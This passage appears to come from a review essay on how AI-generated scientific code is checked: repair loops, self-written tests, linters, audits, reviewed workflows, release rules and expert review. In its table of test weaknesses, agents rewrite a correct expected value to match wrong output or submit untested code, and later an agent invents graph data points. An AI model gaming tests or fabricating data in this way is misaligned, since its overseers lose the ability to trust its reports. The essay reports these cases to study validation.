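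Eleven datasets went through the shuffling test and a check that the average answer was a "yes". Six failed at least one of the two, although a single run could have produced a "yes" for any of the 11. The shuffling test catches an agent that sees patterns in noise, but it would miss the wrong strand setting, because a workflow with that mistake would still correctly find nothing in shuffled data.

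## What automatic checks catch and what they miss

Every automatic check compares a workflow with some expectation, and it can catch only the mistakes that break that expectation. The weakest expectation is that the program will finish without an error. A stronger one is that it will produce a particular number, but that number has to come from a person, a measurement or another program. If it comes from the model that wrote the workflow, the number and the workflow may be wrong in the same way.

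### Running and repairing

Running code and repairing it after each failure removes many errors. In *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026) measured how many rounds of repair this takes. They asked five models to write programs that apply quantum-computing algorithms to problems in physics, chemistry and optimisation, and ran the programs on an ordinary computer. After each round, their system compared the program's answer with a trusted conventional solver's and ended the run if the two agreed within a tolerance. Otherwise, it sent the model the error message or wrong number with an instruction to fix the code, for up to ten rounds.

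The table shows the average success rate of the five models:

| Problem | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a network into two groups with the most links between them | 25.3% | 80.3% | 90.5% |
| Lowest energy of interacting spins in a magnetic field | 29.5% | 78.5% | 88.0% |
| Lowest energy of a hydrogen molecule | 12.8% | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Change over time in a simplified model of charged particles | 0.5% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
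| Lowest energy of strongly interacting electrons | 0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

Most of the gains came within five rounds. On the two easiest problems, the success rate rose from under 30% to around 80% by the fifth round, but on the other three it stayed below 30% after ten rounds.

Unlike most error messages, a wrong number doesn't show what went wrong. GPT-5.2, the best of the five models, failed only 43 attempts on the hydrogen molecule, but in 39 of them the program ran and gave a wrong energy. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed mostly because it mixed ordinary-language explanations into its code.

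Baresi and colleagues conclude that failures shift from crashes to wrong numbers as models improve, but their results support this only loosely. Qwen3-Coder-480B rarely solved the hydrogen problem, yet 87% of its failures there were also wrong numbers. On the problem of strongly interacting electrons, most of GPT-5.2's programs ran out of time.

In half of the runs, the researchers also told the model the correct number after each failure, which made no significant difference. But the conventional solver decided when to stop in every run. In the other half, the model got back only its own number with an instruction to fix the code, which still indicated that the number was wrong, much as the chance to retry did for the agents in OmicsBench. Without the solver, the loop would have ended as soon as a program ran and printed a plausible energy. The result therefore doesn't support the researchers'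 suggestion that developers who have no reference solution may still get a correct program after a few rounds.

The conventional solver's running time also grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so the researchers tested only small ones. The large problems for which people want quantum computers have no reference answer to check against. A researcher can still test a program on a small problem first, which would catch a wrong formula but not an approximation that fails only at larger sizes.

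### Tests that the model writes

When there is no reference, an agent can write its own tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* measured how well this works on 17 finite element tasks, such as calculating how a plate bends or a block vibrates. Fifteen models first wrote the programs without running them. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of its programs correct.

The models also wrote tests for the same tasks. A test counted as a success only if it accepted a correct program and rejected every faulty one that the researchers had prepared for it. The scores for five of the models show that the best programmers did not always write the best tests:

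| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

Six models then worked as agents that could run, test and revise their code. This usually helped. DeepSeek V4 Flash's share of correct programs rose from 32.9% to 65.9% in one of the two agent set-ups. But some results got worse. GPT-5.6 Luna solved one vibration task in all five attempts without running any code, but in none of five as an agent in the other set-up.

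The agents were also inconsistent. Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of getting at least one correct program in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of getting all three correct. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which program is correct. The gap can be much wider on a single task. If three of five attempts succeed, any three chosen from the five will include a success, because only two failed, so the chance of at least one success is 100%. Only one of the ten possible choices contains all three successes, so the chance of three is 10%.

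In 249 runs, an agent submitted a program that was wrong. The agent had tested its work in every one of them. The researchers sorted the weaknesses in these tests into six types, and a run could have more than one:

| Weakness | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of case | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Only general properties | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 checked that a matrix was symmetric and took this as evidence that the formulas were right |
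| Same error in program and test | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material property and used the misreading in both |
| Test changed to fit the program | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Program changed after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna revised a formula and submitted it untested |
| Test too lenient to fail | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so an answer of zero would have passed |

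A perfect cube is a poor test because many mistakes have no effect on it. One such mistake, though not necessarily the one GPT-5.6 Sol made, is to exchange the rows and columns of the matrix that describes an element's shape. In two dimensions:

| Shape | Correct matrix | Rows and columns exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Square | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Slanted | (1, 0.3), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0.3, 1) |

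The two matrices are identical for the square, so any test on a square passes. Checks of general properties can also miss errors. If a program mistakenly doubles every entry of a symmetric stiffness matrix, the matrix is still symmetric, but the simulated structure bends only half as far as it should.

These counts describe the failures well but don't establish their causes. The researchers classified only failed runs, and the successful ones may have had equally narrow tests. The classification also relied on three language models, which each labelled every run. Their labels differed in 145 of the 249 cases, and GPT-6 Astra chose the final label for those.

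The researchers then had one agent write the program and another test it. The tester could run the program but not read its code, and it wrote its tests from the task description. It kept its tests from one version to the next, and only it could submit the program. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them, the chance of three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8%, the highest in the study. It was 84.7% when the two models swapped roles.

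In one run, Fable's first program for a rubber-like material matched a known answer almost exactly when the material deformed uniformly, but it failed several tests when Astra, the tester, tried other loads and shapes. In one test, Astra moved the entire boundary by the same distance. The point in the middle should have moved by that distance too, but it didn't. Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative, and its third version passed all 27 tests and the researchers' own evaluation. The test could expose the error because Astra based the expected result on physics, not on Fable's program.

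It is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the roles, because the researchers never tested Fable or Astra as an ordinary agent. Being able to run code had already raised Claude Opus 5's chance of three correct programs from 65.9% to 77.1%. The testers also approved 16 wrong programs out of 170. Fifteen of these came from two tasks that require the formulas for the same type of plate element, which nearly every model in the study got wrong. A tester probably can't recognise an error in a formula it doesn't know.

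### Checkers for common mistakes

Some practices are mistakes in almost any study, so a checker can look for them without knowing the correct result. A common one in machine learning is data leakage, where information from the test data influences the training. For example, if a program rescales the training set using the average of all the data, including the test data, the model may look more accurate than it is.

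Samsonau's scicode-lint looks for 66 such mistakes. A strong model writes a question about each one in advance, along with examples of correct and faulty code. A small model answers all the questions for each file, which takes one to two and a half minutes on a single graphics card. In one published case, the checker found that the program never passed its random seed setting to the random number generator. A researcher who reran the program with the same seed would have got a different split of the data, with no explanation.

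An automatic check's precision is the share of its warnings that point to real mistakes, and its recall is the share of real mistakes that it finds.

| Code | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 programs with 148 planted mistakes | 58% | 85% |
| Notebooks, leakage while preparing data | 65% | 100% |
| Notebooks, repeated use of the same test data | 80% | 18% |
| Published code that Samsonau used to improve the questions | 62% | Unknown |
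| Other published code | 54% | Unknown |

scicode-lint was right 97.7% of the time on its own small test files, which greatly overstates how well it works on real code. The notebooks are the best evidence because people had labelled the mistakes in them, whereas a model judged the warnings about published code. The checker didn't detect another type of leakage in the notebooks, in which the training and test data overlap.

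A precision of 54% is tolerable if each warning takes a minute to check. But among the most serious warnings in the published code, only 5 of 21 were real. Samsonau had already rewritten the questions over three rounds to reduce false alarms. These fell from 408 to 45, but real findings also fell, from 116 to 85.

A strand setting is harder for this kind of tool to check, because the code doesn't show which kit the laboratory used. A checker could at most warn that the workflow sets the strand without recording where the value came from.

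### Tracing numbers and recalculating them

A report can also misstate what a program calculated. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested two defences against this. One is a provenance check, in which ordinary code traces every number in a report back to a results file and a log of the run. The other is an audit by a language model from a different company than the model that wrote the work.

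Suppose a program's correct output is 1:

| | Log | Results file | Report | Provenance check | Recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 1 | 1 | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Inconsistent error | 1 | 1 | 1000 | Fails | Fails |
| Consistent error | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | Passes | Fails |

Dong made 74 sets of files from correct scientific programs and a faulty copy of each set. In 49 of the faulty copies, the files disagreed with one another, and in the other 25, all the files had the same wrong number. The provenance check flagged all 49 inconsistent copies and none of the 25 consistent ones. The auditor, which read each copy four times, flagged 23 of the 25 consistent copies. For one of these, it calculated from the code that the answer was 1, while the report gave 1000. Of the 23 objections, 21 were sound and two relied on wrong calculations.

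The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 sets that were supposed to be free of errors. Dong read these objections and found that eight were right. Several of the reports, for instance, named a file as the source of the program's inputs when the inputs were in the command that ran it. The other four objections were false alarms. Without Dong's check, the auditor's false alarm rate would have looked three times too high.

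Rerunning the programs caught 70 of the 74 faults. It missed the other four because the comparison treated very small differences as rounding. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, a correct value of 10⁻¹² and a reported value of 10⁻⁹ count as equal, even though the reported value is a thousand times too large. A tolerance relative to the size of the number would have caught these faults, but it needs a special rule for values that should be exactly zero.

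For large analyses, rerunning the program is also more practical than relying on a model's arithmetic. However, all of Dong's programs were correct, and the faults were in the numbers reported in the files. Rerunning a workflow with the wrong strand setting would produce the same wrong table.

Dong ran a similar comparison on data. He made 280 small datasets from rows of four tables of physical measurements and put a fault into half of them. A validator written from the tables' documentation checked for problems such as values outside the permitted range and duplicate rows.

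| | Faulty datasets flagged, of 140 | Clean datasets flagged, of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | 92 | 0 |
| Auditor | 65 | 4 |
| Either | 112 | 4 |

The auditor did best where it had to compare columns. In one dataset, the average radius of three atoms was listed as 1.6 picometres, and the difference between the largest and smallest radius as 135. The auditor pointed out that these can't both be true. The average had been entered in ångströms, a unit 100 times larger, in a column of picometres. But the auditor flagged none of the datasets with duplicated rows, which the validator always caught. Neither detected any of the 20 datasets in which Dong had shuffled the values of the main outcome among some of the rows. Each shuffled value was plausible on its own, and nothing in the documentation determined which row it belonged to.

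Auditing code was harder, partly because the auditor has to know what the code is for. Dong gave the auditor programs that were each meant to solve one step of a SciCode problem. When the instructions began with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because they solved only the one step. Rewriting the instructions around that step reduced this to 36.0%, but it also reduced the share of faulty programs flagged from 87.7% to 72.8%. Some of the programs counted as faulty may have been correct, given the defects that Hu and colleagues found in SciCode.

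On short general-purpose programs that had already passed some tests, the auditor caught much less. One reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs, and eight readings together flagged 30.0%, along with 16.0% of the correct ones. Three families of auditor all missed the same 57 of the 110 faulty programs. Two models rated these 57 and judged that in 44 of them, the task description didn't determine the behaviour that the hidden tests required. One of the raters was the agent that ran the study, and no person checked the ratings. If the ratings are right, even a better auditor would have needed a better task description to catch most of these faults.

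### Reviewed workflows instead of new code

An agent can avoid many mistakes by running a workflow that experts have already checked. The Intergalactic Workflow Commission, a group within the Galaxy community, reviews and tests each of its workflows before publication and again with every new Galaxy release.

The Galaxy Project's *Eight LLMs, one RNA-seq dataset* describes a June 2026 trial of this approach. The data came from a 2023 study that identified SCF1 as a gene that helps *Candida auris*, a fungus that spreads in hospitals, stick to surfaces. In eight runs, agents had to reanalyse the data with two of the Commission's workflows. The models were Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek, and GPT-5.5, which had two attempts.

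Six of the eight runs finished, and all six reproduced the main finding that SCF1 was about 110 to 170 times less active in the fungi that stick poorly than in the one that sticks well. The other two stalled while preparing the data. API costs ranged from $2.82 to $131.83. The most expensive run produced a more polished report, but its scientific conclusion was the same as the cheapest run's.

Two of the runs used the workflows unmodified with identical settings, and their tables of gene statistics matched to 12 decimal places. In Fa and colleagues' repeated runs, the agent wrote its own analysis each time, and the results often differed. Reusing a workflow removes most of this variation because the agent no longer makes the choices inside it, but matching tables can still contain the same errors.

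Mistakes can still happen outside the workflow. SCF1 was labeled `B9J08_001458` in the original study, but the genes were renumbered in a newer version of the genome. Two models removed a zero and looked up `B9J08_01458`, which is a valid label for a different gene whose activity hadn't changed. They reported that SCF1 was unaffected before eventually correcting the mistake. The right label was `B9J08_03708`, which the researchers confirmed by matching the proteins the genes encode.

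The workflow had worked correctly, and none of its tests covered the lookup. The agents had good reason to doubt an answer of "no change" because they had been told to reproduce a published result and to highlight SCF1 in a figure. In a new study, they would have had no such evidence against that answer.

Failures in the connection between the agents and Galaxy were also hard to see. Some tools reported "success" even though an error message appeared further down in the response, so an agent that read only the status would continue as though the step had worked. Some agents waited silently for up to two hours. The Galaxy Project has reported these problems to the developers, and a new release fixes the most common fault in Galaxy itself, which put an unfilled placeholder into a tool's command.

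*Standardizing RNA-seq analysis of fungal pathogens using BRC-Analytics and agentic AI* addresses a related weakness, which is that an agent leaves no record when it changes data itself. The researchers made their agent call Galaxy's tools instead, and Galaxy records the calls. Their results for two published *C. auris* datasets correlated almost perfectly with the original results.

### Rules for releasing results

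Checks rarely settle whether a result is right, so someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. *Structure Before Intelligence* (Acharya, Al Amin and Qin, 2026) derives a rule for this from the losses caused by the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a result is wrong, *W* the loss from leaving the user without a valid result, and *I* the additional loss from releasing a wrong one.

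Withholding the result costs *W*. Releasing it costs nothing if it is right. If it is wrong, releasing it costs *I* + *W*, because the user has been misled and still has no valid result. The average cost of releasing is therefore *p*(*I* + *W*), and releasing is cheaper when

*p*(*I* + *W*) < *W*, which means *p* < *W* / (*I* + *W*).

If *I* is 9 and *W* is 1, the threshold is 1/10. For a result with a 5% chance of being wrong, the average penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for releasing it and 1 for withholding it, so the rule is to release it. With a 20% chance, the average penalty for releasing it is 2, so the rule is to withhold it. Acharya and colleagues set *I* at five times *W*, which gives a threshold of 1/6.

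They tested this rule and several others on 60 cases, most of which contained a fault they had planted. Half of the cases used a workflow that summarises a published comparison of genetic analysis methods, and half used one that simulates an epidemic. Each workflow starts with a shared step and then splits into two branches that each produce a result, so the 60 cases gave 120 results.

A result could not be released if it failed any mandatory check. In a trial case during the study's development, the researchers swapped two labels in the published table, so that results for 50 extra DNA letters around each target region appeared under 100, and vice versa. Every mandatory check passed, and the workflow reported 50 as the better setting. When given a corrected table, the system recalculated everything that depended on it, and the answer changed to 100.

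The researchers also had optional checks, which took more resources to run. The table compares their policies. Results that the system later withdrew don't count as delivered.

| Policy | Wrong results released | Right results delivered, of 120 | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks, stop everything at the first failure | 0 of 48 | 48 | 13.0 |
| All checks, stop only the affected branch | 0 of 64 | 64 | 15.5 |
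| Repair faults, mandatory checks only | 37 of 120 | 83 | 11.1 |
| Repair faults, every optional check | 0 of 119 | 112 | 25.2 |
| Repair faults, random optional checks | 3 of 111 | 101 | 21.8 |
| Repair faults, optional checks and release based on estimated risk | 0 of 106 | 100 | 19.7 |

Stopping only the affected branch saved 16 correct results. Repairing faults delivered even more, but let through 37 wrong results when only the mandatory checks were run. Running every optional check eliminated these errors but more than doubled the cost.

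The risk-based policy, with a threshold of 1/6, also released no wrong results and ran 31% fewer optional checks. However, running nearly the same number of checks at random released only three wrong results, and with 60 cases this difference could be due to chance. Before the optional checks ran, the risk estimates were weak predictors of errors. Given one right result and one wrong one, the wrong one had the higher estimate only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

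The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same team designed the faults and the checks, and it accepted a silent error into the test only if at least one optional check raised an alarm. The estimated probabilities also depend on how often the researchers planted faults, and these faults affected 55 of the 120 results. A laboratory can calculate the threshold exactly, but if it doesn't know how often its own workflows go wrong, it may still have a poor estimate of *p* to compare with the threshold.

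Adding a language model to the system brought no measurable benefit. Three freely available models chose repairs from a menu and reviewed results before release. With Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small 3.2, the outcomes were identical to those without a model. With Gemma 3, the risk-based policy delivered 84 correct results, compared with 100 without a model.

The models approved all 846 results they saw as reviewers, including 132 wrong ones. But they saw only results with no known problem and were instructed to approve such results, so this is little evidence of whether a language model can recognise a wrong result. Dong's auditor, which was free to object, caught most of the consistent errors by recalculating the numbers. A reviewer with the same freedom might have stopped some of the 37 wrong releases, but would probably have blocked some correct results too.

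## What expert reviewers add, and how researchers check in practice

Every check needs an expected result, and supporters of expert validation argue that a person who knows the field often has to supply it. Their argument rests on three claims:

1. Some requirements are in neither the request nor the data.
2. A missing step often leaves no trace in the output.
3. A correct expectation has to come from outside the workflow.

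Even if all three claims are true, the outside information doesn't have to come from a person. Most tests of these claims used research papers, clinical notes or student projects, so their results apply to generated workflows only by analogy.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

Goh, Polster and colleagues (*Rethinking bioinformatics expertise in the era of artificial intelligence*, 2026) give the example of a genome-wide association study, which looks for genetic variants that are more common in people with a disease. A language model can write the code for one, but the right cut-off for discarding poor-quality data depends on the participants and the measuring platform, and the analysis has to correct for ancestry. Suppose a harmless variant is common in one ancestry group, and that group makes up a larger share of the patients than of the healthy volunteers. Without the correction, the variant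 will appear to contribute to the disease.

Goh and colleagues point out that false associations of this kind have entered the literature and later needed correction. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't test how often agents make the mistake. An agent could also recover some of this knowledge by estimating ancestry from the genetic data.

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 72 student projects from a graduate statistics course. The students had fitted models to data such as weekly counts of disease cases. About five other students reviewed each project, and the instructor checked and combined their comments. Four AI reviewers, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different instructions, then reviewed the same reports and code. On average, each AI reviewer raised only 32% to 36% of the issues the human reviewers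 raised.

One project's data contained a huge spike in cases. A student reviewer searched the news and found that a single facility near Atlanta had reported about 12,000 cases at once to clear a backlog. A model that uses the dates as given would treat the spike as a sudden outbreak. None of the AI reviewers raised this point, but they had no internet access and might have found the same article with a search tool.

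All four AI reviewers missed 271 of the human reviewers' issues:

| Theme | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 79 | 29% |
| Interpretation of statistics | 77 | 28% |
| Figures and presentation | 60 | 22% |
| How to improve the model | 40 | 15% |
| Knowledge of the subject or the data | 15 | 6% |

Only 15 of the 271 were mainly about outside knowledge, so the study is much weaker evidence for the first claim than the total suggests. It is better evidence that people interpret results in ways the AI reviewers didn't. In one project, the model fitted the data equally well whatever value a parameter took, and the students suspected that their program had failed to converge. A reviewer explained that this can happen even when the program works correctly. If the data depend only on the sum of two parameters, for example, 2 and 4 will fit as well as 1 and 5 however long the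 program runs.

The counts are approximate because Claude sorted the issues into themes and AI agents decided which human and AI comments matched. The researchers checked a sample of the matches and judged 75% clearly right and 7% wrong. Each AI reviewer could make at most 15 points, so it may have noticed some of the minor issues and left them out.

### Omissions

Language models have trouble noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify what had been deleted from a text when given both the original and the shortened copy. The models did badly, even though simple rules could solve the task. Those models are now old, but a newer study found a similar weakness in a harder setting.

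Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI judges on 500 pairs of medical consultation notes. The notes in each pair were identical except for one error. The flawed note either lacked a fact or contained an added or altered one. The judges could read the consultation transcripts. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note scored below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

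Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one detected omissions better than rewording the prompt or taking votes, neither of which produced usable detection. One version of this method flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. Another flagged 37% and 6.2%, respectively. Both still missed most omissions. Physicians may not share this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

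A generated workflow has no transcript, so the list of expected steps has to come from somewhere else. The projects that Lee and colleagues studied show how much such a list can affect a review. An AI reviewer with a checklist and course notes objected in about 13 of the 16 projects from one semester that the students hadn't compared their model with a simpler one. The AI reviewer with no checklist never raised this. But the checklist may also have drawn attention away from the code. Only the reviewer without a checklist noticed that students in another project had added immigration to a model but never rebuilt it, so the program almost certainly kept running the old version.

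For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors, the most of the 11 AI systems tested, and the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. One of these removed a statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Without that statement, a reader should ask whether they had left out inconvenient results.

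This fits the findings on clinical notes, but Litvak doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so it is unclear how often the systems missed omissions overall. Human reviewers didn't take the test and might have missed the same seven.

### The missing term in TMAP8

TMAP8 is an open-source program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in a fusion power plant. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), Bhave, Simon and colleagues used coding agents to add two validation cases, which compare TMAP8's results with published experiments.

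In one case, Claude Code read a paper about a lithium ceramic damaged by neutrons. The damage creates defects that trap tritium, and heating the ceramic repairs the defects and frees the tritium. The agent's equation for trapped tritium left out the release caused by these repairs, as did the original paper.

As a made-up example, suppose a sample holds 100 trapped atoms. Each hour, 10% of those remaining escape on their own and the repair of defects frees another 20%. After three hours, 34 are left (100 × 0.7³). A program that omits the repair term would calculate 73 (100 × 0.9³), however fast the defects disappear. The real program likewise overestimated the trapped tritium and responded wrongly to the repair of defects.

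Bhave and colleagues found the omission through critical human review and extensive testing, and they report that automated checks alone did not expose it. This is good support for the third claim, because a test built from the paper's equation would have lacked the same term and the program would have passed. The second claim is too strong if it covers every omission, because this one was visible in the output to anyone who knew that repairing defects should release tritium.

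That knowledge may not have had to come from a person. The agent also had the experimental measurements, and the project did not rely on a second agent as a reviewer, so nobody knows whether one would have noticed. The researchers also don't separate the effect of human review from that of testing.

In the other validation case, the problem was in the reference data. The researchers asked an agent to read measurements off a published graph. It ignored some points, made up others and flagged no uncertainty in the result, so a person eventually did the work by hand. A simulation that matched the invented points would have appeared to agree with the experiment.

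### What experts miss

Human reviewers also overlook serious mistakes. Lee and colleagues describe four projects in which all four AI reviewers found a fault that the human reviewers had missed. In one, the students' epidemic model used the number of people currently infected where it needed the number of new infections. If 100 people fall ill every week and each stays ill for three weeks, 300 are ill at any time, but only 100 are new cases. The human reviewers suspected that part of the model fitted badly, but didn't find the cause.

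The code ran normally despite this mistake, as it did with several others that the AI reviewers found. One project ran its main calculation on simulated data instead of real data. Lee and colleagues suggest that human reviewers often miss such faults because they don't usually read and run the code. Their human reviewers were graduate students, and specialists might have done better.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 established specialists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They used no AI graders. A criticism passed if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms passed 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. About 26% of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human had raised.

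The comparison probably favours the AI reviewers somewhat, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers averaged nearly nine and may have included more minor ones. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated humans, often because they didn't know the conventions of a subfield. The argument for expert validation relies on this kind of knowledge.

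Human reviewers seldom raise the same points. In Kim and colleagues' study, criticisms from two human reviewers overlapped 3% of the time, compared with 21% for two AI reviewers. A second human is therefore likely to add more new criticisms than a second AI system would, and one expert's approval leaves a lot unchecked. Experts can also disagree about whether an analysis is sound, as Miao and colleagues' reviewers did, and the tests they write can be flawed.

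Expert time is also scarce. The specialists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours rating criticisms, about nine and a half minutes each. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 51 comments per paper for about $0.30. At the specialists' pace, checking one paper's comments would take around eight hours. Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms.

Agents also produce work faster than people can review it. Bhave and colleagues estimate, without a controlled comparison, that a validation case that once took an experienced contributor four or five days took about six hours with an agent. They found that the burden of review grew with the amount of code and text. Under their project's quality rules, a person other than the developer must verify the software, and an AI reviewer can't replace that person.

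Better instructions can make AI review more useful before an expert gets involved. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and reports that Claude Code found 61% and 73% of them when following a structured review, but only 29% and 34% when reviewing freely. With the structured review, it caught 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by writing and running small programs to check them.

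### Filtering before expert review

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes filtering answers before expert review so that experts have less to read. Passing a wrong answer takes up some of an expert's time, but rejecting a right one may lose a discovery. One-sided verification therefore limits the share of right answers that the filter may reject, for example to 5%, and rejects as many wrong ones as it can within that limit.

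Their system has a proposer and a validator. The proposer splits an answer into parts and searches each part, as well as the whole, for possible errors. The validator takes one proposed error at a time and judges whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the answer. It repeats each judgement 16 times, and the system rejects the answer if the validator calls any one error serious often enough. Like the checklist for clinical notes, a proposed error gives the model something specific to check.

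On one set of mathematics problems, with a 5% limit, the system rejected 70.4% of wrong proofs. A simpler filter, which asked the same model for 16 verdicts on the whole proof, rejected 38.4%. Suppose an expert faces 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are right:

| | Simple voting | Proposer and validator |
|---|---|---|
| Right proofs that reach the expert | 95 | 95 |
| Wrong proofs that reach the expert | 554 | 266 |
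| Proofs read for each right one | 6.8 | 3.8 |

The number of wrong proofs falls by 52% and the expert's total reading by 44%. Across all of Nie and colleagues' tests, wrong answers fell by 46% on average, or 57% after they trained the validator. The system also found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a paper on a famous conjecture in number theory.

The researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they report results on, so a filter with thresholds set in advance might reject more correct answers than the limit allows. Workflows would be harder to filter than proofs, because they may not include the information the validator needs. If the proposer questioned the strand setting, for example, the filter would have to let the workflow through to keep false rejections low, and the expert would still need to ask the laboratory about its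 kit.

### How researchers check generated code

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts from a survey of scientists in July and August 2025. Each respondent described one task they had done with an AI tool and explained how they decided that the output was acceptable. The researchers could classify 506 of the accounts, and many mentioned more than one kind of check:

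| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart or other visual output | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with an earlier or known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI tool to explain the code | 2.8% |
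| Asked another person | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Compared the output with another AI tool's | 0.4% |

Running the code was the only check in 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, but in 7 of the 59 about mathematical or scientific computing. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that involve only the researcher and the AI tool from those that bring in independent evidence. References, known results, other people and hand calculations came up 99 times in total, so at most a fifth of the accounts included any of them. Domain knowledge arguably counts as independent evidence too.

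Respondents also rated their confidence in their ability to evaluate the output. These ratings had no reliable relationship with the kinds or number of checks they mentioned. The ratings rose with respondents' confidence in the AI tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30). Trust in the tool may therefore be replacing some of the checking. But respondents writing a short account may also have left out checks they made, which would hide a real relationship and make the percentages too low.

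The figures don't mean that most respondents were careless. Someone who asks for thicker lines on a chart can see whether the request worked. Looking at the output is much less reliable for a program that merges two tables, because a faulty merge can silently drop rows. Most respondents used ChatGPT, and few used agents. Today's agents run code and write tests without being asked, so automated tests are probably more common now. O'Brien and colleagues expect scientists to spend more of their effort judging whether an agent's checks are suitable.

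*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covers all 868 scientists in the same survey. Those with less programming experience, and those who made less use of practices such as testing, code review and version control, felt that AI tools made them more productive. The best single predictor of perceived productivity was the number of lines of generated code a scientist usually accepted at once (correlation 0.31).

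Scientists may be judging their productivity by how much code they get, without allowing for the time it takes to check it. Beginners may also gain more from the tools, and some respondents accepted long drafts that they planned to rewrite. The survey didn't measure code quality. The relationships are also weak, since experience and development practices together explained only 4% of the variation in perceived productivity.

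### What a useful review covers

The order of a review matters because some checks depend on others. A reviewer can't judge a strand setting without knowing how the laboratory prepared the samples, and judging it is pointless if the workflow answers the wrong question. The reviewer should also have the agent's original logs, because Bhave and colleagues found that AI-written summaries shortened or obscured the agent's decisions.

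For the gene workflow, a useful review would go through these points in order:

1. The question. The reviewer confirms which samples the biologist wants to compare and what would count as an effect. Before opening the workflow, they also list the steps and settings they expect, which makes omissions easier to see.
2. The identity of the data. The reviewer matches each file to a sample and asks the laboratory about the species, the treatment and the kit. Goh and colleagues recommend auditing the data before any AI-assisted analysis, including for missing or inconsistent labels and for batch effects, which are differences caused by processing samples in separate groups.
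3. The steps. The reviewer compares the workflow with the list and asks about anything missing or unexpected. An AI reviewer can help by reading the code for faults, such as a step that uses the wrong file.
4. The settings. Each value that could change the result needs a reason, such as a laboratory record or a published method. This includes any defaults.
5. The intermediate results. The reviewer looks at how many reads survive trimming, how many align to the genome and how many the counting program assigns to genes. A sharp drop at the last of these would point to the wrong strand setting.
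6. An independent comparison. The reviewer checks the result against something that neither the workflow nor the model produced, such as genes whose response to the drug the laboratory has already measured. If there are none, a tiny dataset with an obvious answer can at least test the calculation. One of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents did this with two mock files of a few entries each.

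## Validation before clinical and other high-stakes use

An expert can closely review the samples, settings and intermediate results of a single analysis, but not of every run when a hospital laboratory uses the same workflow on thousands of patients. The laboratory therefore tests the workflow beforehand on samples with known answers and uses the results to estimate how often it will be wrong. Laboratories that diagnose diseases from DNA have had detailed recommendations for this since 2018, before language models could write workflows. The recommendations don't depend on who wrote the code, so they apply to generated code too.

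### What the clinical recommendations require

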